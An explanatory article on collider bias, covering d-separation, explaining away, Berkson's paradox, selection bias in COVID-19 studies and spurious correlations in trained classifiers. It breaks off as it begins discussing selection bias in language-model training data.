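# Collider bias: how conditioning on a common effect links independent causes, and what this does to learned representations

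## Causal graphs and the three ways two variables can be linked

A collider is a variable that two or more other variables cause. For example, rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the sprinkler runs on a timer unconnected to the weather, knowing whether it rained gives no information about whether the sprinkler ran. But once someone sees that the grass is wet, the two become linked. In the version of this example in *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models* (2023), rain and the sprinkler are the only possible causes, so if the sprinkler stayed off, it must have rained. If it did rain, the rain already accounts for the water and the sprinkler is less likely to have run, an effect known as explaining away. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) treats rain on a wet lawn as proof that the sprinkler was off, which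 is too strong, because both may have run.

Collider bias is the mistake of reading such a link as a real connection between the causes. It matters for trained models because they predict from observations, such as photographs, that are often caused both by what the model should predict and by things it should ignore. Conditioning on the observation, or on whether a case was selected for the training data, can make the two statistically dependent even where neither influences the other.

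### Independence and causal graphs

Two variables A and B are independent when knowing the value of one tells you nothing about the value of the other. In symbols, P(A, B) = P(A) P(B) for every pair of values. If it rains on 30% of nights and the timer runs the sprinkler on half of all nights, chosen without regard to the weather, then both happen on 15% of nights.

A and B are conditionally independent given C when they are independent within every value of C that can occur, that is, when P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C). Height and vocabulary are dependent across a whole population, because very short people tend to be children, and children know fewer words. Among people of the same age, say nineteen, height does not help predict vocabulary, so the two are conditionally independent given age. Rain and the sprinkler are independent overall but dependent given wet grass, so neither kind of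 independence implies the other.

A causal graph is a diagram of which variables influence which. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The geneticist Sewall Wright was using such diagrams in the 1920s. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explains the direction of an arrow with a book on a desk. Pushing the book harder changes where it ends up, but changing the book's position does not change the push. Probabilities alone do not capture this asymmetry, because Bayes' rule can turn P(position | push) into P(push | position) and back.

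A causal graph's assumptions lie mostly in its missing arrows. If the graph describes the data correctly, the joint probability of its variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. So once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, its more remote causes give no further information about it. This is the Markov condition, and it lets us test the graph against data.

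### Chain, fork and collider

Take two variables A and B with a third, M, between them. The arrows can run in three ways.

In a chain, A → M → B, A influences B through M. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, give the example of rain wetting the pavement and John slipping on it. Rain and slipping are dependent, because rain makes slipping more likely. But if we already know whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the probability that John slipped.

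In a fork, A ← M → B, M causes both A and B. For example, age affects both height and vocabulary in children. A and B are dependent, but holding M fixed makes them independent. In a study of A's effect on B, M is called a confounder because it produces an association that could be mistaken for that effect.

In a collider, A → M ← B, A and B both cause M. In Geiger and Pearl's example, rain and a broken pipe can each make the pavement wet. Rain and broken pipes are independent, but they become dependent once we know that the pavement is wet. The joint probability of A, B and M is P(A) P(B) P(M | A, B). Summing over all values of M leaves P(A) P(B), because the probabilities of M given A and B sum to one, so A and B are independent. If we instead fix M at one value, the factor P(M | A, B) remains. In general it can't be split into a function of A times a function of B, so A and B become dependent.

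| Arrangement | Example | A and B before conditioning on M | A and B after conditioning on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → M → B | rain, wet pavement, slipping | dependent | independent |
| Fork, A ← M → B | height, age, vocabulary | dependent | independent |
| Collider, A → M ← B | rain, wet pavement, broken pipe | independent | dependent |

In both the chain and the fork, the two outer variables are associated but become independent after conditioning on the middle one, so observing these three variables cannot distinguish the two structures, however much data is collected. In the collider, the outer variables are independent but become associated after conditioning on the middle one. Controlling for a confounder therefore removes a misleading association, while controlling for a collider creates one, which makes the common advice to "control for" as many variables as possible unsafe.

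### The d-separation rule

Most graphs have more than three variables, and two of them may be connected by several routes. Judea Pearl's rule of d-separation (the d stands for "directional") handles the general case by checking each route piece by piece. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Given a set of variables on which someone conditions, a path is blocked if at least one of the following holds:

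- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set.

A descendant is any variable that can be reached by following arrows forward. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given the conditioning set. The rule includes descendants because an effect of the collider is evidence about the collider. For example, a report that someone has slipped suggests that the pavement is wet, which in turn is evidence about rain and pipes.

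*On the Independencies Hidden in the Structure of a Probabilistic Logic Program* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) gives a five-variable graph for trying the rule. The season influences both the rain and a sprinkler, which in this example is controlled by a weather sensor. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the road, and a wet road is more likely to be slippery. The arrows are season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → wet, sprinkler → wet and wet → slippery.

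Two paths connect rain and sprinkler, one through the season (a fork) and one through the wet road (a collider). Without conditioning, the fork is open, so rain and sprinkler are dependent. Conditioning on the season blocks the fork, and because the collider is already blocked, they become independent. Conditioning on the road being slippery as well makes them dependent again, because slipperiness is a descendant of wetness and opens the collider. Geiger and Pearl reach the same result on a graph of the same shape with numbered variables. Adding a variable to the conditioning set can therefore make two variables independent, and adding another can make them dependent again.

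Every path between season and slipperiness passes through the wet road, so conditioning on wetness blocks them all. Wetness is the middle of a chain on these paths, but it is a collider on the path from rain through wetness to the sprinkler. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path, so conditioning on it can close one path and open another.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper identify a third route, season → rain → wet ← sprinkler. They reason that if the road is slippery, learning that it is summer makes rain less likely and the sprinkler therefore more likely. Season also affects the sprinkler directly in this graph, so the route through rain changes a dependence that would exist anyway. Conditioning on rain as well blocks this route.

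If the graph is right, any independence the rule identifies can be trusted. Geiger and Pearl show that it holds in every distribution that fits the graph, and that the rule finds every independence the graph implies. An open path, however, does not guarantee dependence. In an example from Cho, a cause raises one intermediate variable and lowers another by the same amount, and the outcome is the sum of the two. The effects cancel, so the cause and outcome are independent despite two open paths. Such coincidences require finely tuned numbers. For variables with two values, Rückschloß and Weitkämper cite a theorem by Meek that such coincidences occur only when the probabilities solve one of finitely many polynomial equations. An open path therefore means dependence in nearly every case, though the dependence may be weak.

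### What conditioning means in practice

Conditioning on a variable means looking at the distribution of other variables given its value. Researchers do this in ways that look quite different, but the same rule applies to all of them.

The simplest way to condition on a variable is to discard rows of a table. Cho describes this as sampling all the variables and keeping only the samples in which the conditioning variable has the chosen value. People often do this without thinking of it as a statistical operation. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* supposes that ear infections and throat infections are independent in the general population. They are not independent among patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic, since a patient without an ear infection must have come for some other reason, and a throat infection is a likely one. Attendance is the collider,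 and anyone who collects data at the clinic has conditioned on it. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out that the same happens in any study where entry depends on variables that both the exposure and the outcome affect. Entry into a dataset is written S, with S = 1 for the cases that are included.

Adding a covariate to a regression conditions on it without discarding any cases, because the remaining coefficients describe associations among cases with the same value of that covariate. *Gene-environment dependencies lead to collider bias in models with polygenic scores* recounts work by Day and colleagues on sex and the genetic variants for height that lie outside the sex chromosomes. The two have no plausible connection, but both affect height. When the researchers included height as a covariate, a robust association between sex and the variants appeared. As with the lawn, the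 association comes from holding a common effect fixed. A woman as tall as a given man has, on average, more of the variants that make people tall. Conditioning on an effect of a collider can also create an association. In an example from *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, one of the predictors is only an effect of a collider, but including it is enough to give a nonzero coefficient to a variable that is independent of the outcome.

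Prediction is the third form of conditioning, and the most important one for trained models. Cho describes learning as estimating a conditional distribution from data. A classifier with input X and label Y estimates P(Y | X), so it conditions on each image it classifies. If the image is a common effect of the label and another variable, the task itself involves conditioning on a collider, however carefully the data were gathered.

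Conditioning on a variable is different from changing it. If you find the grass wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. That inference doesn't hold if you wet the grass yourself with a bucket, because its wetness then tells you nothing about the rain or the sprinkler.

### A cow, a camel and a background

The standard illustration in machine learning comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A developer trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, because of how people took and collected them. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it does well in training but fails on pictures of cows at the beach.

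The label Y is the animal, cow or camel. The nuisance Z is the background, which should not decide the label. The input X is the image. The animal and the background both determine its pixels, so the graph contains Y → X ← Z and X is a collider. (In other tasks the arrow between label and input may point the other way.) The core features F are the part of the input that is informative about the label and unaffected by the nuisance, here the animal's shape. The representation R = r(X) is the vector that the network computes from the image and uses to make its final prediction.

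Arjovsky and colleagues' example of the cow and the camel is a thought experiment, but real classifiers fail in the same way. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows classifiers labelling a land bird photographed against water as a water bird, and a small dog outdoors as a big dog.

The association between cow and pasture is a spurious correlation, a term with two meanings. In statistics it means a non-causal association, one due to chance or to a third variable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious in this sense. It is also dependable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Arjovsky and colleagues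 call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They compare environments, which are separate sources of data. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the association is present in both but differs in strength, so it is spurious in this second sense.

A correlation can also be unstable when one variable causes the other. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a numeric label Y causes a feature, which equals Y plus some noise. The best coefficient for predicting Y from that feature is σ²/(σ² + ½), where σ² determines how much Y varies in the environment. The coefficient is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when σ² is 20, but it would be 0.5 when σ² is ½, so a predictor trained in the first two environments would make large errors in the third.

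Machine-learning researchers use the term "spurious correlation" even more loosely. Bell and Wang began with a sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was one a human would not use, or caused social harm. Cho leaves open whether a predictive model should drop every non-causal dependence or only the unstable ones. Unstable dependences are the ones that harm a classifier on new data, and in that sense a spurious correlation is an association between Y and Z that can change between training and use. This definition has a practical limitation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the training method proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues can discard a spurious correlation only if its strength varies across the training environments. If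 a background accompanied cows equally often in every environment, it would look as stable as the animal's shape.

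## How conditioning on a common effect makes independent causes dependent

The d-separation rule identifies which variables can become dependent when we condition on a collider, but not the direction or strength of the dependence. For two independent causes and one common effect, we can calculate both with Bayes' rule.

### Two coins

Suppose we toss two fair coins. Let A = 1 if the first lands heads, B = 1 if the second lands heads, and C = 1 if at least one of them does. The four possible outcomes each have probability 1/4. Learning that C = 1 rules out only two tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes. The first coin lands heads in two of them, so P(A = 1 | C = 1) = 2/3, up from 1/2.

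Now suppose we also see the second coin. If it shows heads, the probability that the first coin shows heads falls back to 1/2. If it shows tails, the first coin must show heads, so the probability rises to 1. Across all tosses with C = 1, the correlation between the coins is −1/2.

Neither coin influenced the other. The strong association comes entirely from leaving out the quarter of tosses in which both coins landed tails. A record of every toss would show no association.

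When the second coin shows heads, the probability that the first does too returns to its original 1/2. A head on the second coin is enough to make C = 1, so C = 1 no longer gives any information about the first. More generally, as long as A doesn't make C less likely when B is present, finding B can cancel the increase that C produced in the probability of A, but it can't push that probability below its original value.

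### The odds ratio for two binary causes

Most effects don't follow a strict rule like "at least one head". Let s(a,b) be the probability that C = 1 when A = a and B = b, and write its four values as s11, s10, s01 and s00. If A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(A = a, B = b | C = 1) = P(A = a) P(B = b) s(a,b) / P(C = 1).

The odds ratio is a convenient measure of association here. It is the odds of A = 1 when B = 1, divided by the odds of A = 1 when B = 0. A value of 1 means independence, a value below 1 a negative association and a value above 1 a positive one. Among cases with C = 1, the odds of A are P(A = 1) s11 / (P(A = 0) s01) when B = 1, and P(A = 1) s10 / (P(A = 0) s00) when B = 0. Dividing one by the other cancels the base rates and leaves

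odds ratio = (s11 · s00) / (s10 · s01).

For the coins, this odds ratio is (1 · 0) / (1 · 1) = 0, the strongest negative association possible. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) also gives the covariance of A and B given C=1 as P(A=1) P(A=0) P(B=1) P(B=0) / P(C=1)² times (s11·s00 − s10·s01). How common the causes are therefore affects the size of the covariance but not its sign. If A and B were already associated in the population, conditioning on C=1 multiplies their population odds ratio by s11·s00 / (s10·s01).

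The dependence need not be negative. In the table, s11 = 0.8 and s10 = s01 = 0.4, and only s00, the chance of the effect when neither cause is present, varies. The two middle columns assume that A and B are fair coins.

| s00 | Odds ratio given C = 1 | P(A = 1) given C = 1, B = 1 | P(A = 1) given C = 1, B = 0 | Odds ratio given C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
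| 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With s00 = 0.1, either cause alone multiplies the chance of C by four, but the two together multiply it by only eight. Each cause partly substitutes for the other, so A and B are negatively associated among cases with C = 1. With s00 = 0.4, neither cause alone changes the chance of C, but the two together double it. Finding B in a case with C = 1 then makes A more likely.

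With s00 = 0.2, each cause doubles the chance of C and the two together quadruple it. The function s then factorises into a part that depends on A and a part that depends on B, so the causes stay independent among the selected cases but become dependent among the rejected ones. The probability of rejection is 0.8 with neither cause, 0.6 with either one alone and 0.2 with both, which gives an odds ratio of (0.2 · 0.8) / (0.6 · 0.6), or about 0.44.

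If A and B both affect C, they are always dependent given at least one value of C. To see why, let s11 be the probability that C = 1 when A = 1 and B = 1, s10 the probability when A = 1 and B = 0, and so on. Suppose A and B were independent both when C = 1 and when C = 0. Then s11·s00 = s10·s01 and (1 − s11)(1 − s00) = (1 − s10)(1 − s01). Expanding the second equation and using the first gives s11 + s00 = s10 + s01. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and the same product are the same pair. So either s11 = s10 and s00 = s01, and B has no effect on C, or s11 = s01 and s00 = s10, and A has no effect on C. Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models*, also finds that the causes can be independent given one value of C, but are independent given both values only if the arrow from A or B to C is missing.

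Nguyen and colleagues give a rule for the sign of the association. If both causes push C in the same direction, whatever the value of the other cause, the association is negative for at least one value of C. If they push in opposite directions, it is positive for at least one value. Two causes that both make selection more likely are therefore not necessarily negatively associated among the selected cases, because the negative association may occur among the unselected ones.

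Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, extend the result beyond binary variables. They model the logarithm of the selection probability as δ0 + δ1A + δ2B + δ3AB, where δ3 measures the interaction between the causes. When both causes are binary, exp(δ3) is exactly the odds ratio above. Selection shifts the slope in a regression of B on A by δ3 if B is binary (logistic regression) or a count (Poisson regression), and by δ3σ² if B is continuous with normally distributed errors of variance σ². Without an interaction, the slope is correct, but the intercept still shifts, by δ2σ² in the continuous case.

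Selection rarely follows that model exactly, so Gkatzionis and colleagues also simulated 10 million cases at a time under three other selection rules, with a binary A. The bias was no longer linearly related to the interaction term of the true rule, but it was linearly related to the interaction they estimated by fitting the log-additive model anyway. Inverse probability weighting corrects for selection by giving each selected case a weight of one over its probability of selection. Analysts often leave interactions out of the weighting model, even though the interaction creates the bias.

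Whether selection introduces bias also depends on the measure of association. If A and B are already associated in the population, selection without an interaction preserves their odds ratio but can change their risk ratio, which is the probability that B = 1 when A = 1 divided by the probability that B = 1 when A = 0.

### Berkson's hospital patients

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) described the problem decades before anyone drew it as a graph. A laboratory scientist divides animals into two groups, treats one and then counts the results. A statistician working from hospital records sorts patients into groups after every effect has happened. Berkson argued that the resulting two-by-two tables can call for different interpretations even though they look the same. The problem is now known as Berkson's paradox or Berkson's bias.

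Berkson's example was diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. In Nguyen and colleagues' adaptation of his tables, 100,000 of 10 million people have diabetes, and 3% of people have cholecystitis whether or not they have diabetes. In one scenario, the chance of entering the hospital sample is 0.41% with neither disease, 0.56% with diabetes alone, 0.45% with cholecystitis alone and 0.93% with both. Having both diseases raises the chance by more than the product of their separate effects, so the diseases are associated in the hospital sample. There, cholecystitis affects 4.9% of diabetics and 3.3% of everyone else, an odds ratio of about 1.5.

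Other admission rates can reverse the sign of the association. With chances of 0.5%, 5.5%, 3% and 10.2% in the same order, the odds ratio is about 0.31, and about 5% of the diabetic patients have cholecystitis, compared with about 16% of the others. Doctors at different hospitals could therefore conclude that diabetes promotes gallbladder disease or that it protects against it, when neither is true in the population.

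Researchers have made this kind of mistake. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts how a professor, Henschen, found a negative correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer in autopsy data. At the end of the 1950s, its author and the physician Willem van der Linden used a small numerical example to show that different death risks could produce this correlation even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. An autopsy series includes only people who have died, and both diseases cause death.

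Causal graphs later gave such cases a single description. According to *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004), poorly chosen controls in case-control studies and patients who drop out of cohort studies create bias through the same structure. In both, the analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of the exposure and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Bias can therefore arise even if neither the exposure nor the outcome causes selection.

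### Explaining away

People who built expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from evidence, began to study explaining away, the pattern in the wet lawn example. The idea is associated with Judea Pearl.

*Explaining away*, a University of Toronto lecture slide that credits Pearl, gives an example in which a house can jump because a truck hit it or because there was an earthquake. Each cause has log-odds of −10, or about 1 chance in 22,000. The log-odds that the house jumps are −20 with neither cause, and each cause adds 20. Once the house has jumped, the probability that a truck hit it is about one half. Learning that there was an earthquake cuts that to about 1 in 11,000. This is still twice the truck's original probability, because the house is nearly certain to jump when both causes occur but has only an even chance of jumping when one does.

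In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990, put online in 2013), Henrion and Druzdzel studied how people reason about an effect with two possible causes. In their example, Harry sneezes in a new acquaintance's house, which could mean a cold or an allergy to a cat. He then notices small paw-prints, and later hears a small dog bark. Most participants easily saw that the paw-prints make a cold less likely, and that the bark makes it more likely again because the dog accounts for the paw-prints.

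In their program, the probability of a cold starts at 0.08 and rises to 0.52 after the sneeze. Calculating from the same inputs gives about 0.27 once Harry sees the paw-prints, and the program gives 0.44 after the bark. A dog's bark has nothing to do with colds, but it raises the probability of one through two successive cases of explaining away.

Henrion and Druzdzel also proved that explaining away occurs exactly when the odds ratio derived above is below 1. When it is above 1, evidence for one cause makes the other more likely. In *Explaining 'explaining away'*, Wellman and Henrion (1993) use the term "product synergy" for the property that determines which case applies.

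Conditioning on a common effect can make its causes negatively or positively associated, as two standard models show. In a noisy-OR, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if all of them fail. The causes are then always negatively associated given that the effect is present. In a noisy-AND, the causes mostly work together to produce the effect, and the association can be positive. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, a fire that produces smoke needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. After seeing smoke, finding the flammable material can make a source of ignition more likely.

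The exception found above also occurs in a noisy-OR, where the causes stay independent if the effect is absent. The probability that the effect is absent is the product of each cause's separate chance of failing to produce it, so it factorises. Agosta's example is a house whose owners may have a blue Persian cat, a red tabby or both. The two cats are competing explanations for paw-prints on the furniture. If we search the house and find no prints, each cat is less likely to live there, but learning about one still gives no information about the other.

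An unobserved cause can reverse the sign of the association between A and B given C = 1. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, construct an example with a third cause, W, independent of A and B. When W is present, the probability of C is 0.99 with both A and B, 0.8 with only one of them, and 0.6 with neither. When W is absent, these probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0. Given C = 1, A and B are negatively associated whether W is known to be present or known to be absent. But if W is unobserved and present half the time, the averaged probabilities are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3. The odds ratio between A and B given C = 1 is then (0.99 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.2, so the association is positive. It is positive whenever the probability of W is between about 0.13 and 0.85. This reversal cannot happen if the causes combine through a noisy-OR.

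### Evidence about the effect instead of the effect itself

Often we observe only an effect of C, such as a report of it. Let D be a descendant of C that A and B influence only through C. The likelihood ratio λ = P(D = 1 | C = 1) / P(D = 1 | C = 0) measures how strongly D = 1 supports C = 1. If a witness is nine times as likely to report heads when there was a head as when there was none, λ = 9. P(D = 1 | a, b) is proportional to 1 + (λ − 1) s(a,b), so the odds-ratio formula still works with this expression in place of s.

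For the two coins, the odds ratio is 1/λ. A perfect witness has an infinite λ, which gives the odds ratio of 0 found earlier. The odds ratio is 1/9 when λ = 9 and 2/3 when λ = 1.5, so the dependence weakens as λ falls toward 1. It disappears only at λ = 1, when the witness speaks at random. If λ is below 1, the report makes a head less likely and the association becomes positive. For example, after a fallible report of "no heads", finding one head shows that the report was wrong, which raises the other coin's chance of heads back to one half.

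Weaker evidence can produce stronger dependence, so conditioning on a descendant of a collider can link causes that stay independent given the collider itself. In the table's case with s00 = 0.2, A and B are independent given C = 1. If we know C only through a report with λ = 9, the odds ratio is (7.4 · 2.6) / (4.2 · 4.2), or about 1.09. The causes become dependent because an imperfect report mixes in some cases with C = 0, where they are dependent. Druzdzel and Henrion show that, with a binary C, the dependence disappears at λ = 1 and at no more than one other strength of evidence.

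Nguyen and colleagues describe a study that samples hospital patients at random, regardless of why they were admitted. Selection into the sample is a descendant of hospitalisation, but nobody outside the hospital can be selected, so λ is infinite. The bias is as strong as in the full set of patients, and a larger sample would estimate the biased association more precisely without reducing the bias.

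Most demonstrations of this bias use hypothetical cases or simulations. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* reports evidence of it in real records, in a study of obesity, diabetes and rotator cuff tears (a shoulder injury). The paper suggests that the same bias may arise wherever doctors order scans for patients with symptoms and researchers study only those who were scanned.

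### Normally distributed causes

For continuous variables, the simplest case has two independent normal causes A and B, each with variance 1, and a common effect C = A + B + noise, where the noise has variance v. The variance of C is 2 + v. Conditioning on C takes away from the covariance of A and B the product of their covariances with C, divided by the variance of C. That leaves 0 − (1 · 1) / (2 + v) = −1 / (2 + v). The variance of A shrinks in the same way, from 1 to (1 + v) / (2 + v). Dividing one by the other gives

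correlation of A and B given C = −1 / (1 + v).

Without noise the correlation is −1, because A must equal C minus B. It is −0.5 when v = 1 and −0.1 when v = 9. Unlike in the binary case, it is the same for every value of C, so no value leaves the causes independent. Its sign depends on the signs of the two causes' effects on C. If C is A minus B plus noise, A and B tend to rise together when C is fixed, and the correlation is +1 / (1 + v).

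If a descendant D is C plus further noise of variance w, then D is A + B plus noise of variance v + w. The correlation between A and B given D is therefore −1 / (1 + v + w), which is smaller in magnitude than the correlation given C but never zero. Similarly, *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) finds that in larger linear graphs, conditioning on variables further downstream of a collider generally produces less bias.

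People who select cases usually set a threshold instead of one exact value. Suppose v = 0 and we keep only pairs whose sum is positive. Because the sum A + B and the difference A − B are independent, the threshold narrows the spread of the sum but doesn't change the spread of the difference. The correlation between A and B among the kept pairs is −1/(π − 1), about −0.47. If we keep only the tenth of the pairs with the highest sums, it is about −0.71. A stricter threshold brings the correlation closer to −1, its value when the sum is fixed exactly.

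Statisticians disagree about how much this matters in practice. The argument concerns the M-structure, a graph in which one hidden cause influences A and C, and another influences B and C. A and B are independent until someone adjusts for C. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the resulting bias in linear models is proportional to the product of all four path coefficients, which measure the strength of each arrow. If every variable has variance 1 and every coefficient is 0.5, the correlation after adjustment is about −0.07. A single hidden common cause acting on A and B with the same strength would produce a correlation of 0.25.

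Ding and Miratrix (2014) conclude in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* that bias from the M-structure is often not a serious concern and that conditioning on a covariate is generally the better choice. They also find that small departures from the exact M-structure tend to increase the bias from confounding faster than the bias from the collider. Their results support the long-standing advice, opposed by Pearl and others, to adjust for everything measured before treatment.

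The bias is small here because the studied variables are not direct causes of the collider and the effects are weak and linear. If A and B cause C directly, again with coefficients of 0.5, their correlation given C is −1/3, which is five times as large. In the coin example, the common effect has no noise, so once it is known, observing one cause can determine the other.

### Selection with no common effect

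The derivations for binary variables needed only a rule that keeps some combinations of values more often than others, not the fact that A and B cause C. Price (2026) illustrates this in *Retrieving the Baby* with the digits of π and e. Assume that, across decimal places, the four combinations of odd and even digits occur equally often. If we keep only the places where the two digits are not both odd, an odd digit in one number guarantees an even digit in the other. The arithmetic is the same as for the two coins, although the digits have no causal effects.

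Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, proposes the name "Correlator" for any variable that induces correlations between others when held fixed. Colliders are typically Correlators, but a Correlator need not be a collider. This matters for data work because a script that deletes rows by comparing two columns creates an association between them, whether or not the deletion counts as an effect of the columns.

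According to Reichenbach's principle, if two things are correlated, one causes the other or they share a common cause. Selection is a recognised exception. Quantum physics also seems to violate the principle, because in experiments based on the work of John Bell, measurements on pairs of particles far apart give correlated results that no ordinary common cause can produce. An influence from one particle to the other would have to travel faster than light. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that these correlations fall under the same exception.

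In an example with ordinary coins, Alice and Bob each choose one of two settings, toss a coin, and send their setting and outcome to Charlie. Charlie keeps each record with the probability that quantum theory assigns to that pair of outcomes under those settings, and throws away the rest. His decision is a collider because it depends on what both of them sent. The records that remain show the quantum correlations, although Alice and Bob never influenced each other.

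In the usual experiment, however, physicists don't discard results afterwards. They prepare the particles in a chosen state before measuring them, so the state is causally upstream of the results. *Taming Entanglement* (Price and Wharton, 2025) illustrates the difference with an urn of tiles. Each tile records a starting state C, two settings and two outcomes A and B. When the settings match, the outcomes agree if C = 0 and differ if C = 1, and the rest is random. With equal numbers of C = 0 and C = 1 tiles, A and B are uncorrelated. Keeping only the C = 0 tiles makes A and B agree whenever the settings match.

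The link between A and B depends on whether we exclude tiles with C = 1 before or after the draw. Suppose A had been different on one of the tiles we kept. If we throw away the tiles with C = 1 after drawing them, B might have stayed the same, because the tile could have been one that we threw away. If the urn never held any tiles with C = 1, B would have been different too. Price and Wharton argue that physicists find this second, stronger connection in real experiments.

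Under d-separation, conditioning on the upstream state C cannot open a path, because C has no causes in the graph and so cannot be a collider or the descendant of one. If A and B are dependent once we fix C, some path between them was already open. They were independent in the mixed urn only because the two kinds of tile were equally common. If 70% of the tiles had C = 0, A and B would agree 70% of the time when the settings match, and the correlation would be visible without any selection. With a collider, the causes are independent before selection whatever their probabilities.

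Price acknowledges that the lack of correlation in the full set of cases depends on assuming that every possible starting state is equally likely. One option is to postulate this. Another is to draw on a different type of experiment, in which the corresponding variable is a measurement result that nobody controls and quantum theory makes its four values equally likely. Even if the assumption is right, the proposal takes the joint pattern of state, settings and outcomes as given and does not explain why quantum systems follow it.

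## How the choice of training data conditions on a common effect

A training set contains only the cases that someone photographed, wrote about or decided to keep. These cases all have S = 1, so a model trained on them learns probabilities given S = 1. If the label and the nuisance both influence which cases get in, S is a collider, and conditioning on it can make them dependent, as conditioning on clinic attendance did for ear and throat infections.

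The data don't show that this dependence is conditional, because S has the same value in every row. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) gives the example of guessing someone's gender. For a random person born in 1801, a guess is no better than a coin toss. If the person has a Wikipedia page, "man" is the better guess, and it is more likely to be right than for someone with a page born in 2001, because women's chances of getting a page have changed. People can distinguish these two cases because they know about both Wikipedia and the world outside it. A model trained only on such pages gets only data in which birth date and gender are dependent.

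A selection graph is a causal graph that includes S, with an arrow into it from everything that influences inclusion. The d-separation rule works as before, except that S is always in the conditioning set.

### COVID-19 samples

Early in the pandemic, researchers looked for the causes of COVID-19 in data on hospital patients, people who had taken a test, and volunteers. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) argue in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that the illness and its supposed causes can both influence who ends up in such samples.

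Griffith and colleagues measured how selective COVID-19 testing was in UK Biobank, a large British health study. When test data first became available in April 2020, they covered 1,410 of the study's 486,967 participants. Of the 2,556 characteristics the researchers checked, 811 (about a third) were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medication, ancestry, air pollution and socio-economic status. Infection also makes a test more likely, so any of the 811 could be associated with infection among tested participants without being associated with it in the population.

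One disputed link was between infection and ACE inhibitors, which are drugs that lower blood pressure. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested an infection. In an earlier, smaller release of the same data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, however, the drugs looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these subsets. People on the drugs often have heart disease or diabetes, so they may watch their health more closely and be keener to use the app. People with symptoms may also be more likely to remember to report. But the direction of the bias is hard to predict, because the sickest people may be too ill to report anything.

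Their clearest illustration is a hypothetical scenario in which only health workers and people with severe symptoms can get a test. As in the two-coin example, a case is kept if at least one of two things is true. Everyone tested who is not a health worker is severely ill, so health work looks protective even if exposure at work makes the illness worse. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* later presents this pattern as a finding of early studies.

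Other early reports suggested that smoking protects against infection. Griffith and colleagues tested how easily selection could produce this result if smoking had no effect. They assumed that 27% of the population smoked but only 5% of the sample did, and varied the other selection strengths over a plausible range. In 40% of the combinations, smoking appeared to at least double or at least halve the odds of infection. Nobody knows which combination was the real one, so 40% is not the probability that the smoking result was false.

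Selection does not always harm prediction. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model trained on people tested in London should also predict test results well in the North East of England, as long as the same factors lead people to get tested in both places. The associations that selection created then improve the model's predictions. The same model would do worse at predicting who is infected in the whole population, where most people have not been tested.

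### Dates, places and pronouns in language models

McMilin applies this reasoning to text. In the assumed graph, a person's gender and the date or place of their life both affect their access to resources, and access affects whether anyone writes a biography of them. The arrows are date → access ← gender and access → S, so access is a collider and S is its descendant. The label Y is a gendered word such as "he" or "she", the input X is the rest of the sentence, and the date or place is the nuisance.

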